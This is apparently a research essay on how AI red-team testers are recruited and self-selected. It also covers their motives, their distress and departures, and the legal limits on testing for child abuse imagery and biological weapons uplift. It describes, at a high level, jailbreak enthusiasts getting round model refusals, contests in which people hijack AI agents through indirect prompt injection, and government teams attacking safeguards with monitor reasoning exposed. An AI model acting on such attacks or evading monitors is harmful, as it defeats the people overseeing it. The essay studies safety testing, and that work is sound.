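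Since the company's staff choose the first topics, they might not recruit anyone who knows about a harm they haven't thought of. Ahmad and colleagues partly address this by letting the outside experts refine or widen the list. In exploratory campaigns, testers can often probe whatever they like. But even then, a group of chemists and security researchers will probably think of different dangers than a group of social workers would.

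The body of the paper gives no head counts and doesn't report how any group actually divided by age, gender, country or language. OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* (2024) lists what outside testers examined in the o1 models, including attack planning and the safe use of scientific knowledge, but it also doesn't give the number of testers or describe them.

Gillespie and colleagues report that OpenAI consulted more than 50 experts before releasing GPT-4 in 2023, mainly people with backgrounds in cybersecurity or in trust and safety, the field that deals with abuse on online platforms. This seems slightly at odds with OpenAI's statement that it prioritized the natural sciences, though they could both be true. A count of the experts by field would show how closely the group matched that priority.

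Such a count could go in a system card, the document a developer publishes about a model's testing and risks. Ahmad and colleagues list testers' backgrounds among the details that a developer "might choose" to disclose.

In an open call, OpenAI invited individuals to apply to its Red Teaming Network by 1 December 2023. It listed 26 fields of interest, including chemistry, law, child safety and steganography (hiding messages). OpenAI looked for proven expertise in a relevant field, a passion for improving AI safety, fluency in more than one language and no conflicts of interest. It also wanted people from groups that such work had traditionally left out, and it treated technical ability as optional.

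These criteria select for motive as well as knowledge. Of two people equally skilled at getting a model to produce vile material, the one who cares more about AI safety would be the stronger candidate. Unlike Claru's advertisement, the call didn't list tolerance of disturbing content among its criteria.

Members might give as little as five to ten hours a year. OpenAI chose among them for each project and preferred new perspectives in later rounds. It promised to pay everyone who took part in a project but didn't state a rate. Members also had to sign confidentiality agreements, which may have put off academics who need to publish, although OpenAI said membership itself wouldn't stop anyone from publishing their research.

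Money may not be the main attraction for experts. Gillespie and colleagues write that AI companies reward their outside partners with prestige, free use of models or job opportunities "rather than dollars". OpenAI, by contrast, promises payment, but prestige and access could still matter to people who are also paid. Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that early access to a model may give testers an unfair advantage in their own research or business. People who could gain from early access therefore have an extra reason to apply, which a social worker with no use for an unreleased model lacks.

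### Contractors and crowdworkers

AI companies increasingly outsource red teaming, often to firms overseas, according to Gillespie and colleagues. Smaller developers that can't afford their own red team may hire specialist companies. For an early study, Anthropic used several hundred crowdworkers with no special training, who both attacked the model and judged its answers.

Recruiters' requirements now vary widely. Mercor requires professional experience, which would have excluded many of the people who could do Anthropic's early tasks. "Contractor" can therefore mean an experienced specialist or someone who has just found a paid task online, and readers can't tell which kind did the testing if a report mentions only contractors.

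Some of the least visible people in this work label output that others have produced, so they judge output more than they attack models. The e-commerce tester whom Ren and colleagues interviewed said companies had so much material that they handed it to huge outside teams who only check it against the rules.

Gillespie and colleagues don't estimate how many people do this kind of contract work, where they live or what they earn. They point out that the work becomes harder to trace when companies break it into pieces and spread it across several countries. A developer might know only its supplier's name, and not which workers turned the task down.

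### Contests, public exercises and volunteers

Public exercises are open to more kinds of people. The best known took place in 2023 at DEF CON, one of the largest hacking conferences. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025) describes three more that the non-profit Humane Intelligence ran with government bodies in late 2024.

Two later contests ran on Gray Swan Arena, a website where people compete to break AI models. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) and *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) report the results. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, sponsored both contests alongside leading AI companies. The contestants attacked AI agents, models that can use tools such as email or a web browser to carry out tasks.

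| Exercise | Who could take part | Reported scale | What people tested | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DEF CON, 2023 | Conference volunteers, including novices and children | Over 2,000 people | Harmful output from large language models | Gillespie and colleagues |
| US national pilot, September–October 2024 | Any US resident aged 18 or over | 457 enrolled | Harmful food advice, faulty travel plans, film and TV spoilers | Kennedy and colleagues |
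| CAMLIS security conference, October 2024 | People chosen from the 30 top scorers in the US pilot | Two teams | Office software with generative AI | Kennedy and colleagues |
| Singapore challenge, late 2024 | People taking part in person or online | Nine countries and languages | Bias in different languages and cultures | Kennedy and colleagues |
| Agent contest, March–April 2025 | Red teamers worldwide | $171,800 in prizes | Harmful actions by AI agents | *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* |
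| Agent contest, published 2026 | Members of the public | 464 participants | Hidden instructions that hijack AI agents | *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* |

The participants at DEF CON were varied but far from representative of the public. They included cybersecurity consultants, computer science doctoral students and professional red teamers. The organisers removed technical barriers so that people who couldn't program could take part, but even these novices were people who attended a hacking conference.

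The US pilot was more open, since anyone could enrol from home, but the topics it tested were very mild. One task was to make a film and television guide reveal spoilers. Someone who would refuse to seek out instructions for terrorism could happily do that, so the 457 enrolments are weak evidence of who would agree to test extreme content.

The CAMLIS exercise then narrowed this group by skill. The organisers picked their red teamers from among the 30 top scorers, about one in fifteen of the 457 people who had enrolled. Kennedy and colleagues say the resulting team came from a broad range of backgrounds, cultures and disciplines, which may well be right. But they don't break the team down by age, gender or occupation, so readers can't compare it with everyone who enrolled or with the American public.

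Prizes probably favour people with time as well as skill. The 2025 contest paid for the number of successful attacks, for speed and for being first to break a model. In the contest published in 2026, 464 people made 271,588 attempts, an average of about 585 each. They submitted 67,634 for judging, and 8,648 succeeded. A few enthusiasts may have made most of the attempts, in which case the people behind most of the results would be less varied than a group of 464. These contests also dealt more with hijacked software than with disturbing text, and skill at one may not carry over to the other.

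Some volunteers join public red-teaming events mainly to learn. Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, in *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest*, interviewed 26 people and observed three such events as participants. They conclude that the events teach people how AI systems fail, but restrict the public to testing systems that companies have already built. A large turnout may therefore help educate the public without adding many determined testers. Gillespie and colleagues add that unpaid work takes a lot of effort to organise and has no obvious way to grow.

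### Why people attack language models

The most detailed study of testers' motives is *Summon a demon and bind it* (Inie, Stray and Derczynski, 2025). The researchers interviewed 28 people in December 2022 and January 2023, in the first weeks after ChatGPT appeared. They started with the people most active in online discussions about breaking language models and asked each one to suggest others. The interviewees included research scientists, a game designer, an artist and someone who handled inventory at a cannabis farm.

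Curiosity and fun were strong motives, and concern about the harm models could do played some part. Inie and colleagues also labelled some passages of the interviews as being about popularity or commercial incentives. They chose not to count how many people held each motive, because they wanted to map the possible reasons and their sample could not show how common each one was.

For these people, the appeal was largely in finding a model's limits. One interviewee defined red teaming as getting a model to do something its creators did not want. That differs from an interest in violent or sexual material, although the researchers did record finding bad content among the goals. Someone can love getting round a safeguard and still dislike reading the output, so many keen attackers might drop out when the topic becomes extreme.

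The interviewees also said they meant no harm. Inie and colleagues acknowledge that people would be unlikely to admit to crimes in an interview, and they had looked for people who shared their attacks openly. Their findings therefore describe enthusiasts better than they describe criminals, who have good reason to keep a working attack secret.

For *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents*, Grosse and Ebert (2025) used Prolific, a website that pays people to answer surveys, to screen 3,270 UK adults in the summer of 2024. They kept the 906 who used chatbots at least once a week. Of these, 231 had tried at least once to get an answer that a chatbot had refused to give, about 28% of those who answered the question.

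People could choose more than one motive, and 129 chose exploring the chatbot's limits, 121 chose entertainment and 120 chose wanting specific information. But the survey offered only these three reasons, so it can't show whether status, money or concern about safety also mattered. Many of the refused requests may also have been harmless. One person was writing a book with a gory scene, and another thought the chatbot had misunderstood.

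Professional researchers have career reasons as well. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 22 people who create or reuse collections of attack prompts. Some became interested after seeing users share their successes online. Others wanted to solve a technical problem, help models comply with European law, or fix the weaknesses that red teaming exposes. One started by entering a competition.

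All 22 researchers had a background in computer science, and 15 were doctoral students. They lived in eight countries, so the group was fairly international but very narrow in its training. One of them said he didn't much like work that was all about rewriting prompts, because it contributed little technically. If other researchers feel the same, academic rewards may draw people away from patient manual testing, whatever they think of the content.

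### Who is missing from these studies

Studies of testers also depend on volunteers. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues invited 76 people to be interviewed, starting with those whose work was most popular. Only 3 of the 16 who worked in industry agreed, compared with 19 of the other 60. Confidentiality rules are a likely reason. The study includes few company staff, who may test models before anyone else sees them.

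Women are scarce in several of the samples, partly because of recruitment. Inie and colleagues interviewed 28 people, 24 of whom were men. The researchers had approached twelve people who weren't men, but only four accepted. The final sample could therefore make women seem rarer among people who attack language models than they are.

The UK survey is better evidence on this point because it surveyed a broad sample of adults rather than recruiting people for their interest in attacks. Women made up 42% of regular chatbot users but only 26% of those who had tried to get round a refusal. People who said they knew more about chatbots also tried it more often, and both differences were statistically significant. However, when Grosse and Ebert combined gender, age, technical knowledge and other features in one statistical model, it did not reliably predict who had tried. The survey also provides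 little evidence about paid testers, whose job is to attack models.

This survey comes closest to comparing people who attack models with people who don't, but it didn't measure personality. The interview studies by Ren and colleagues, Inie and colleagues, and Alvarado Garcia and colleagues didn't compare testers' personality or risk tolerance with those of people who had declined the work. Such a comparison may have been published elsewhere. The evidence on testers' backgrounds and motives, such as their youth and curiosity, can't replace it because it doesn't show whether testers are unusually calm about violence.

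A company that lets testers opt in to extreme projects already knows which of them accepted and which preferred milder ones, so it could compare the two groups by giving both the same questionnaire.

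## How do consent, distress and departures filter the testers?

Organisers let people decline extreme content because viewing it at work can make them ill. Since 2013 the American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual has recognised that post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) can follow repeated exposure at work to details of other people's traumas, including through pictures and films (Gauthier, Ali and colleagues, *I've Seen Enough*, 2025). Much of the evidence comes from content moderators, who review online posts and remove those that break the rules. Companies have paid tens of millions of dollars in settlements to moderators with PTSD, according to *Measuring the Mental Health of Content Reviewers, a Systematic Review* (2025).

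Testers who can't refuse the material haven't really consented to it. An organiser who takes consent seriously therefore has to accept that some will decline at the start and others will leave once they have seen the work.

### What a tester can refuse

*Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* describes unusually careful consent arrangements. The researchers recruited students and graduates of regional South Korean universities, whom many Koreans look down on, and asked them to make chatbots produce demeaning stereotypes about people like themselves. The advertisement warned of offensive content, and 117 people expressed interest. The researchers screened applicants for symptoms of trauma, such as disturbed sleep and constant alertness, and turned away seven who had them. The 20 who took part could stop at any time and still receive their full $38.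 One ended the 45-minute task ten minutes early.

Gillespie and colleagues note that other organisers use warnings, breaks and opt-outs, or let testers choose topics they can tolerate. These arrangements probably skew the results in different ways. Asking people to opt in to a whole project removes anyone who declines from the topic altogether. Letting testers skip single outputs keeps them in the pool, but they are likely to skip the worst ones, so their ratings may make the model look milder than it is. Moving people to another topic after a few weeks limits how much they see, but it also means replacing them just as they get good at the work.

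People also need to know what they are agreeing to. For *AURA*, Zhang, Amores and colleagues (2024) surveyed 67 people who moderated content, labelled data or red teamed AI systems, and interviewed 22. One interviewee had expected "a really easy job" and found that it wasn't. In a later workshop, another worker said they had fully understood what the work involved, but called their team's current job description "absurdly vague". If a description is vague, people find out how much they can tolerate only after they start, so more of the self-selection happens through quitting.

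### Harm to AI testers

Zhang and colleagues did their research in the summer of 2023 and included only nine red teamers in the survey and seven in the interviews. Many of these red teamers also did other content work. Across the whole group, some people described intrusive thoughts, guilt and constant alertness, and one said the job was "scarring" their brain for money. On average, though, they rated their sleep between fair and good, and nightmares and intrusive thoughts were rare.

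Zhang and colleagues found signs of moral injury, the distress of doing or witnessing something that violates one's own values. One interviewee had to study white supremacist blogs to learn how the writers used language. They also report that the better people were at red teaming, the worse they could feel about themselves for making the model produce something harmful. The researchers don't say how many people felt this way. If the feeling is common, the most skilled testers may have the strongest reason to leave.

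Pendse, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2025), in *When Testing AI Tests Us*, develop this into a general argument about how red teaming differs from content moderation. A moderator judges material that somebody else has made, while a red teamer imagines being a harasser or a terrorist, works out what that person would ask for, gets the model to produce it, records the result and starts again. They call this "interactional labor" and argue that helping to create the material carries risks beyond those of seeing it.

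Their evidence that taking part adds to the harm comes mostly from other activities. American veterans who had killed people in war had more symptoms of PTSD than other veterans, even after accounting for how much violence each had seen. Actors who played patients with depression or cancer for medical trainees began to have similar symptoms in daily life. In a virtual-reality version of Stanley Milgram's obedience experiment, people who gave electric shocks to a simulated learner showed physical signs of stress, although they knew she wasn't real. Participants showed some stress even when she communicated only by text.

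The text-only experiment is the closest of these to testing a chatbot, but feeling stressed during an experiment isn't the same as suffering lasting harm. The veterans had killed real people, which is very different from asking a model to describe a killing. The comparisons make it plausible that playing the attacker is harmful in itself, but they don't show how often or how badly it harms AI testers.

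Pendse and colleagues also slightly overstate the interview findings. They list poor sleep, intrusive thoughts and constant alertness as problems that Zhang and colleagues found among red teamers, but Zhang and colleagues reported most of these for content workers in general. When Zhang and colleagues later showed their findings to 14 workers in workshops, moral injury was one of the three problems that the workers were least inclined to recognise. Only one participant identified as an AI tester, so this response is weak evidence about red teamers.

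One red teamer in the interviews liked working from a prepared list of prompts because it allowed them to think, "I didn't come up with this". This preference gives some support to the idea that it matters whether testers create the material themselves. If other testers feel the same, those who stay may be the ones who prefer to run other people's attacks, and they may invent fewer of their own.

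The South Korean researchers measured testers' distress and negative emotions before and after the task. Both rose, with effects of about one standard deviation, which psychologists consider large. Five of the 20 testers reacted badly enough for the researchers to recommend follow-up support. One tester described a pounding heartbeat, and others felt ashamed or worried about their future. But 14 of them said that 45 minutes was too short and were disappointed to stop. People can evidently find this work upsetting and still want to continue.

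The South Korean study has no comparison group, so it can't separate the effect of attacking a chatbot from the effect of spending 45 minutes reading insults about oneself. It also dealt with stereotypes, which are much milder than extreme content. No tester reported lasting distress, but the researchers offered counselling for only a week.

Some organisers have reported better experiences. Pendse and colleagues acknowledge that the crowdworkers in Anthropic's early red-teaming study felt positive about their tasks. Nobody used the therapists on call at the 2023 DEF CON exercise, and its organisers concluded from this that it had been safe. Gillespie and colleagues object that people who need help often don't ask for it, because of stigma or because they don't recognise the need.

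Automated attacks don't remove the exposure either, because somebody still has to check the results. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* warns that reviewers face much the same material as people who attack models by hand. The team had read accounts of murder, abuse and self-harm that its simulations produced.

The evidence is limited, though many people now do this job. Zhang, Milton and colleagues wrote in *The Human Factor in AI Red Teaming* (2024) that few researchers, if any, had studied red teaming itself, and that confidentiality agreements often hid the practice.

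### What surveys of moderators found

Researchers have studied content moderators more thoroughly, but they have misreported some of the results. Pendse and colleagues cite a survey of 188 moderators as finding that 93.1% had moderate to severe distress. In the original paper, *Content moderator mental health, secondary trauma and wellbeing*, Spence and colleagues put that figure at 34.6%. The 93.1% includes everyone except the 6.9% who scored in the healthy range, so it also counts people with only mild distress.

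The correct figures are still worrying. Of the moderators, 53.0% scored above the threshold for needing clinical help. Spence and DeMarco later surveyed 160 moderators at one company, and just over a quarter had moderate to severe distress, according to MDX, the researchers' university. In that survey, *Content Moderator Mental Health and Associations with Coping Styles*, moderators who saw distressing material every day were significantly more distressed than those who saw it less often.

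Gauthier and colleagues used more specific measures. They surveyed 166 moderators who worked for international contractors, mostly in Asia and Latin America. They separately studied 45 people in the United States, comparing moderators with workers who labelled data or provided technical support. In both samples, about 26% of moderators had probable PTSD and 42% to 49% had probable depression. In clinical interviews, the American moderators' PTSD symptoms were 1.5 standard deviations more severe than those of the comparison workers.

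That comparison is better evidence of harm than a survey of moderators alone, because both groups did screen work in the technology industry. But it is small, and the workers had chosen their own jobs, so people who were already unwell might have been more likely to become moderators. Working conditions matter too. When Spence and colleagues accounted for supportive colleagues, feedback about the value of the work and guilt about taking breaks, the link between exposure and distress was no longer significant.

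### Who is left to answer the survey

All these surveys reached people still in the job, or at least still identified with it. Occupational researchers use the term "healthy-worker effect" for the error of judging a job by the workers who remain after those it harmed have left.

Suppose that 100 people start testing violent content, and after six months 40 of them are seriously distressed. Twenty of the distressed people quit, and so do six of the others, for ordinary reasons such as a better offer. A researcher who then surveys the remaining 74 people finds that 20 are distressed and reports a rate of 27%, although the rate among those who started was 40%. The departures also raise the share of the team who can tolerate the material from 60% to 73%, even though no individual's tolerance has improved.

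If the company then replaces the 26 who left, the same thing happens to the newcomers. After several rounds, the team may be mostly people the content doesn't trouble. A manager could conclude from this calm team that people get used to the work.

The moderators Spence and colleagues surveyed had been in the job for more than four years on average, and those with longer service were no more distressed than newer ones. Moderators often say they become desensitised, meaning that the same material affects them less over time. Spence and colleagues suggest that the people who say this may simply be those who didn't leave. Gauthier and colleagues excluded anyone who had done the job for less than three months from their international sample, so it doesn't include people who couldn't bear the first few weeks.

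Researchers have to follow the same people over time to separate desensitisation from departure. Savio, Balammal and colleagues (2025), in *Longitudinal comparison of psychological outcomes of professional content moderators*, followed 311 moderators at TaskUs, an outsourcing company that employs the researchers. All 311 answered surveys in their first three months and again after five to ten months, but only 131 answered a third survey after 11 to 16 months. The others may have quit, declined to answer or joined too late to reach the third survey, and the researchers don't know how many fall into each group. They acknowledge that this problem, which they call survival bias, may have affected the results.

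The average scores below compare the 131 with the other 180 on secondary traumatic stress, which resembles PTSD but comes from contact with other people's traumas. The scale runs from 10 to 50. The averages for the 180 were calculated from the published averages for the whole group and for the 131.

| Group | First survey | Second survey | Third survey |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Answered all three surveys (131) | 20.2 | 20.4 | 21.2 |
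| Missed the third survey (180) | 21.8 | 22.3 | – |
| Everyone who answered | 21.1 | 21.5 | 21.2 |

The people who dropped out had been slightly more stressed from the start, as the healthy-worker effect would predict. The gap is only about a fifth of a standard deviation and could be due to chance, but it is large enough to hide a trend. Between the first and third surveys, the average stress score barely changed among everyone who answered but rose by about one point among the 131. That rise wasn't statistically significant either, so the safest reading is that stress changed little among those who stayed.

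As they gained experience, the moderators who stayed reported slightly more burnout and slightly less satisfaction from helping people, rather than the drop in stress one might expect if they were getting used to the material. However, the survey didn't measure how disturbing they found particular images, so they could have become harder to shock without feeling any better. TaskUs screens applicants psychologically and gives moderators paid time for resilience training, so its staff may be sturdier than most to begin with.

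Surveys can also err in the other direction, making the job look worse than it is. Spence and colleagues recruited through professional networks and social media, and distressed moderators may have been keener than contented ones to answer a questionnaire about their mental health. It is hard to say which error is larger without knowing who left and who ignored the survey.

The evidence on departures among AI testers is mostly anecdotal. For example, an e-commerce tester in China told Ren and colleagues about people who gave up testing pornographic output. Zhang and colleagues questioned people who were doing content work at the time, and the South Korean researchers watched their testers for less than an hour, so neither study could measure how many testers quit or how they differed from those who stayed.

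### When refusing costs money

The South Korean testers lost nothing by stopping, but a contractor paid by the project who turns down a violent one may have no other work that week. Mercor's more sensitive projects are optional, but contractors are freer to decline them when the company has plenty of milder work to offer.

Microsoft's Copilot reviewers and the staff who received xAI's waiver faced a harder choice than people deciding whether to answer a job advertisement, because they already had the job and had more to lose by refusing.

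Contractors may also get less help if the work harms them. Everyone in the survey by Zhang and colleagues had access to professional support such as therapy, but one interviewee who had done red teaming said that wellbeing sessions "are not for vendors", meaning workers from outside firms. Pendse and colleagues cite a moderator who lacked the right health insurance and so had to ask full-time colleagues for money to see a psychiatrist. They add that confidentiality agreements and short contracts make it risky for testers to complain publicly.

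Financial pressure, like higher pay, can make the tester pool more ordinary by bringing in people who dislike the material, but the pool may then contain more people who are being harmed. The healthy-worker effect should also be weaker, because people who can't afford to leave will still be there when a researcher surveys the testers.

A more ordinary pool of testers isn't necessarily better, because reluctant testers may not try very hard. Many content workers in Zhang and colleagues' study felt that their employers judged them by hours worked or the amount of content reviewed. A tester who hates the topic could meet such a target by collecting mild violations and never looking for severe ones. Nobody in these studies checked whether testers do this, but an organiser shouldn't take a low refusal rate as proof that people are comfortable with the work.

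### Does tolerance make a better tester?

It is reasonable to want testers who can tolerate the material, because finding a rare failure can take hundreds of attempts, and someone who feels sick after ten won't make them. The workers Zhang and colleagues interviewed listed resilience as a job requirement. Pendse and colleagues argue that prolonged stress can make people less creative, which would make distressed testers less inventive attackers, though they treat this as a question for future research. Neither study compared how many failures tolerant and less tolerant testers found.

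The case is weaker when testers have to judge how bad an output is. One interviewee said that becoming hardened to harmful content "can cloud" their judgement, and a survey respondent reported feeling less empathy and compassion. These are only two people's impressions, and the interviewee was not a red teamer but someone who spent long days on reports of toxic content. But they point to the danger that a tester's sense of what is shocking may drift away from the public's without the tester noticing.

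The same workers thought that the job required empathy as well as resilience, and the two may be hard to combine. Gauthier and colleagues cite experiments in which more empathetic people picked up fear more readily from watching others suffer. If the work upsets such people more, they may be the first to leave. In the moderators Gauthier and colleagues studied, however, negative thoughts about oneself and the future, ongoing stress and a habit of coping by avoidance consistently predicted PTSD and depression, while empathy did not.

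In the South Korean study, testers who scored higher on what the researchers call "bias detection sensitivity" made more successful attacks, with a correlation of 0.49. This suggests that sensitivity may help, but the researchers describe the analysis as exploratory, and 20 people are too few to confirm this. The testers also rated the outputs themselves, so sensitive testers may have been better at provoking the chatbot, or they may have recognised harm in answers that other people would have considered harmless.

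Either ability would be useful, and an organiser could lose both if sensitive people are filtered out. The loss probably matters less when the harm is obvious. Almost anyone can tell that a model has described a killing in detail. Someone who has read hundreds of such descriptions can tell too, but may rate it as less severe than a new tester would.

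## Who takes part when the content is illegal or could enable mass harm?

Organisers testing whether a model could help build a biological weapon usually want volunteers to show expertise, promise secrecy and give some reason to be trusted. For child sexual abuse material, the criminal law may bar everyone from testing, however qualified. Where testing is allowed, screening adds to self-selection, because the people who pass the checks still chose to apply.

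### Credentials, secrecy and clearance

In May 2025 the UK AI Security Institute began attacking the safeguards meant to stop OpenAI's models from helping with biological weapons. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025) describes the government team as a mix of biosecurity and red-teaming specialists. OpenAI gave the team unreleased versions of its safeguards, models with some guardrails removed, and the written reasoning of the models that monitor conversations. It also switched off the system that bans accounts. The team submitted more than a dozen detailed reports of weaknesses.

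OpenAI points out that real attackers would have none of this help, and that some of the failures would be much harder to find without it. The testers were deliberately unlike attackers, which suits a search for failures, but the number of reports doesn't indicate how many weaknesses an ordinary criminal would have found.

Expertise can also determine whether a test finds anything. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government body, had specialists in cybersecurity and AI agents test ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that uses a computer on someone's behalf. They found two security flaws but at first thought attackers couldn't exploit them. After further analysis, they found a way that worked about half the time. A team with less skill or patience might have stopped at the first conclusion.

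Requiring credentials excludes people who taught themselves. This is sensible for judges, since someone without training may not be able to tell a workable plan from one that only sounds right. It is less sensible for testers who attack the model, because real attackers don't need credentials and self-taught people may try things that a professional would dismiss.

Confidentiality agreements can deter campaigners and journalists as well as academics. Developers have more reason to require secrecy when they share more inside information, so tests that give more access may draw from a narrower range of testers.

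Security clearance is a government's permission to see classified information. It matters most for nuclear weapons, because much of the relevant knowledge is secret and a physicist without clearance couldn't check a model's answer against it. In the US, clearance normally requires citizenship, and investigators look at an applicant's criminal record, debts, drug use and foreign contacts. These checks are there for good reasons, but they exclude most immigrants and many people who have broken the law. A cleared team may therefore know a lot about weapons but have little first-hand knowledge of how criminals work.

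An information hazard is true information that could do harm if it spread. Organisers don't want to teach testers anything dangerous, so they have a reason to turn away amateurs who don't already know the correct answers. They may also hold back results. Before publishing their laboratory trial, Hong and colleagues had a board of specialists in biosecurity, virology and national security assess the risks and authorise publication. Similar caution can keep readers from learning who did a test, although a count of testers by profession, age and gender would seldom endanger anyone unless the team was so small that a hostile state could identify its members.

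Gatekeepers sometimes exclude a whole organisation. The Trump administration asked American developers not to share new models with the UK institute before release, then dropped the request, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), which cites the Telegraph. The request could have denied a team of government experts access to unreleased American models for reasons unrelated to their skill. Companies can also exclude the UK institute, because it relies on their voluntary cooperation. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a research group, complained about this in July 2026. It wants a regulator with the power to compel access, according to MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026).

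Independent researchers have less protection than government teams. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* assessed seven leading developers and found that none comprehensively protected outside research. *Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation* warns that companies' rules against misuse make some researchers fear that they will lose their accounts or face legal action. It adds that companies' own access programmes represent a limited range of communities. A biologist who repeated the UK institute's attacks from an ordinary account would look much like a terrorist to OpenAI's monitors, and might lose the account.

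Together these barriers can leave very few people. Suppose 1,000 scientists know enough about a disease to judge a model's answers, one in ten could pass the organiser's checks, and one in five of those wants the job. Only 20 remain, so any opinion they share could have a large effect on the results. Biologists who believe AI could help terrorists seem more likely to volunteer than those who think the danger is exaggerated, and they might rate the same answer as more dangerous. This is an inference, because neither the government tests nor the uplift studies described below compared experts who accepted such work with experts who declined it.

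### When a successful test is a crime

In many countries, a tester who gets a model to produce an image of child sexual abuse commits a crime. Hanson (2025), a British Home Office minister, wrote in *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments*, about new legislation, that companies were legally blocked from testing whether a model could produce such material, or faced significant legal risk if they tried. Developers therefore could not tell when their safeguards failed or check whether a fix had worked, he added. On this account, the law had left some of this work with no testers at all, which is a more serious problem than having unrepresentative testers.

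Section 111 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* lets the Secretary of State make regulations that give authorised testers a defence to certain crimes. This power took effect on 29 June 2026, but a tester is protected only after ministers have made the regulations and authorised that tester. It is unclear whether ministers have made any regulations.

The defence could cover more than images of children. The relevant crimes include possessing extreme pornography, sharing intimate images and possessing a manual on how to abuse children. A text model could write such a manual, so both people who test chatbots and people who test image generators may need authorisation.

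The list also includes the Act's new offence of making, possessing or supplying a tool designed to create sexual abuse images of children, which carries a maximum sentence of five years in prison. Ministers had not set a start date for this offence when the testing power took effect. According to the government's factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, the offence is aimed at people who adapt models for abuse and won't criminalise AI developers. The testing defence could let approved organisations possess these tools to study them.

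Ministers will have a lot of control over who does this work. The Act lets them attach conditions to an authorisation, suspend or withdraw it, and charge fees to recover their costs. The regulations can make breaking the conditions a crime punishable by a fine. Large companies with legal departments could cope with this more easily than a small charity or a university researcher.

The UK government wants to authorise testers from both technology companies and child safety organisations, according to the BBC's *UK seeking to curb AI child sex abuse imagery with tougher testing*. Staff at a child protection charity might recognise signs of abuse or grooming that an engineer would miss, so including them could make the pool of testers more capable as well as larger.

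People who work for an authorised organisation will presumably still be able to refuse the material, and many will want to. Self-selection would therefore start again among the few people the law allows to test, and the problems of testers becoming distressed and leaving would follow. The government plans to bring together experts in AI and child safety to oversee the testing, guard against leaks and support researchers whom the work might affect emotionally, according to PublicTechnology's *New laws aim to tackle AI generated child abuse material* (2025).

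American law is less settled. Tech Policy Press' *How Congress Could Stifle the Onslaught of AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* reports that no federal law protects companies or researchers who want to run these tests. Pfefferkorn (2024), in *New Paper on AI-Generated CSAM*, explains that the US constitution protects some but not all AI-generated material as free speech. Testers can't know in advance which kind a model will produce. In Britain, creating or possessing any of it is illegal, according to the factsheet. Gullon-Scott (2026), in *Why A US Ruling On AI Child Abuse Images Would Not Survive*, examines this divide and what it means for investigators.

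Riana Pfefferkorn, a policy fellow at Stanford, wants Congress to create a safe harbour that would shield responsible testers from prosecution. In an opinion article summarised by the news site Newser, she compares AI testers to cybersecurity researchers, whom the Justice Department protected only in 2022, after major attacks by Russian hackers. Congress has been considering a narrower exemption, described in BillTrack50's *Safe Cloud Storage Act* (2025). The bill, which moved to its second chamber in May 2026, would protect cloud companies that store abuse material for the police, but not people who test models.

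Developers and researchers may face some legal risk even if they never ask a model for an illegal image. *Criminal Liability of Generative Artificial Intelligence Providers for User-Generated Child Sexual Abuse* (2026) concludes that providing a model can expose them to liability for what users make with it, depending on the kind of image, the model's purpose and how they moderate content. They therefore have a reason to test their models, even though the law on the images discourages testing.

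Where the law is uncertain, the people who test anyway may be those with the best lawyers or the least fear of prosecution. One way around this problem is to check a model for harmful capabilities without having it generate anything. WebWire's *New method aims to keep kids safe from illegal AI-generated content* announced in July 2026 that researchers had developed a way to do this. If the method is reliable, it would also spare people from looking at harmful output.

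### Recent uplift studies in biology

The trial by Hong and colleagues, in which novices worked through an imitation of making a virus, is the largest public randomised study of its kind. The novices could have at most two weeks of hands-on experience with the relevant laboratory methods. They had to be adults who could follow written instructions in English and were free for the whole study. The researchers paid them by the hour, with a bonus for finishing.

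These people were new to laboratory work, but half came from the biological sciences. About a third came from other technical or scientific fields, and 18% from the humanities and other subjects. Most had little experience, with 84% scoring 10 or less on a 30-point experience survey.

Models did not detectably help people complete the core tasks, which only about 6% of participants managed. Specialists and skilled forecasters had predicted that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the model group would succeed. With so few successes, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, so it can't rule out a fairly large effect. Hong and colleagues later pooled the results from all five tasks and estimated that a model made success on a typical task of this kind 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range of 0.74 to 2.62.

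Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, found a much larger effect on work done at a computer. Participants answered biology questions and worked on longer problems, spending up to 13 hours on the most involved ones. People who had models were 4.16 times as accurate as people who had only the internet (95% range 2.63 to 6.87).

The researchers recruited two groups. Ten people with backgrounds such as English, philosophy and political science answered written questions over two months, alternating between tasks with models and tasks without. Another 47 people had technical or scientific backgrounds and could program in Python. They worked on the coding problems, usually one each, and the researchers randomly decided who could use models.

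All 57 participants counted as biology novices because they reported little or no experience of complex biological experiments, but several had already evaluated AI models or practised writing prompts. The researchers say participants ranged from students to expert red teamers. Most of those who did the written tasks were staff working in person for hourly pay. A red teamer who knows no virology is a plausible attacker, but is probably better at getting answers from a chatbot than most other virology novices.

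Experts had attempted four of the eight sets of tasks using the internet alone, and novices with models beat them on three of those four. But the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question and couldn't use a model or consult a colleague. The result is therefore weak evidence that a novice with a model could match a specialist working normally, and it is no evidence of practical laboratory skill.

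The two studies probably reached different results mainly because their tasks differed. A chatbot can supply the answer to a written question, but participants have to keep cells alive themselves. The participants also differed, and since no one took part in both studies, it is impossible to say how much of the gap was due to them.

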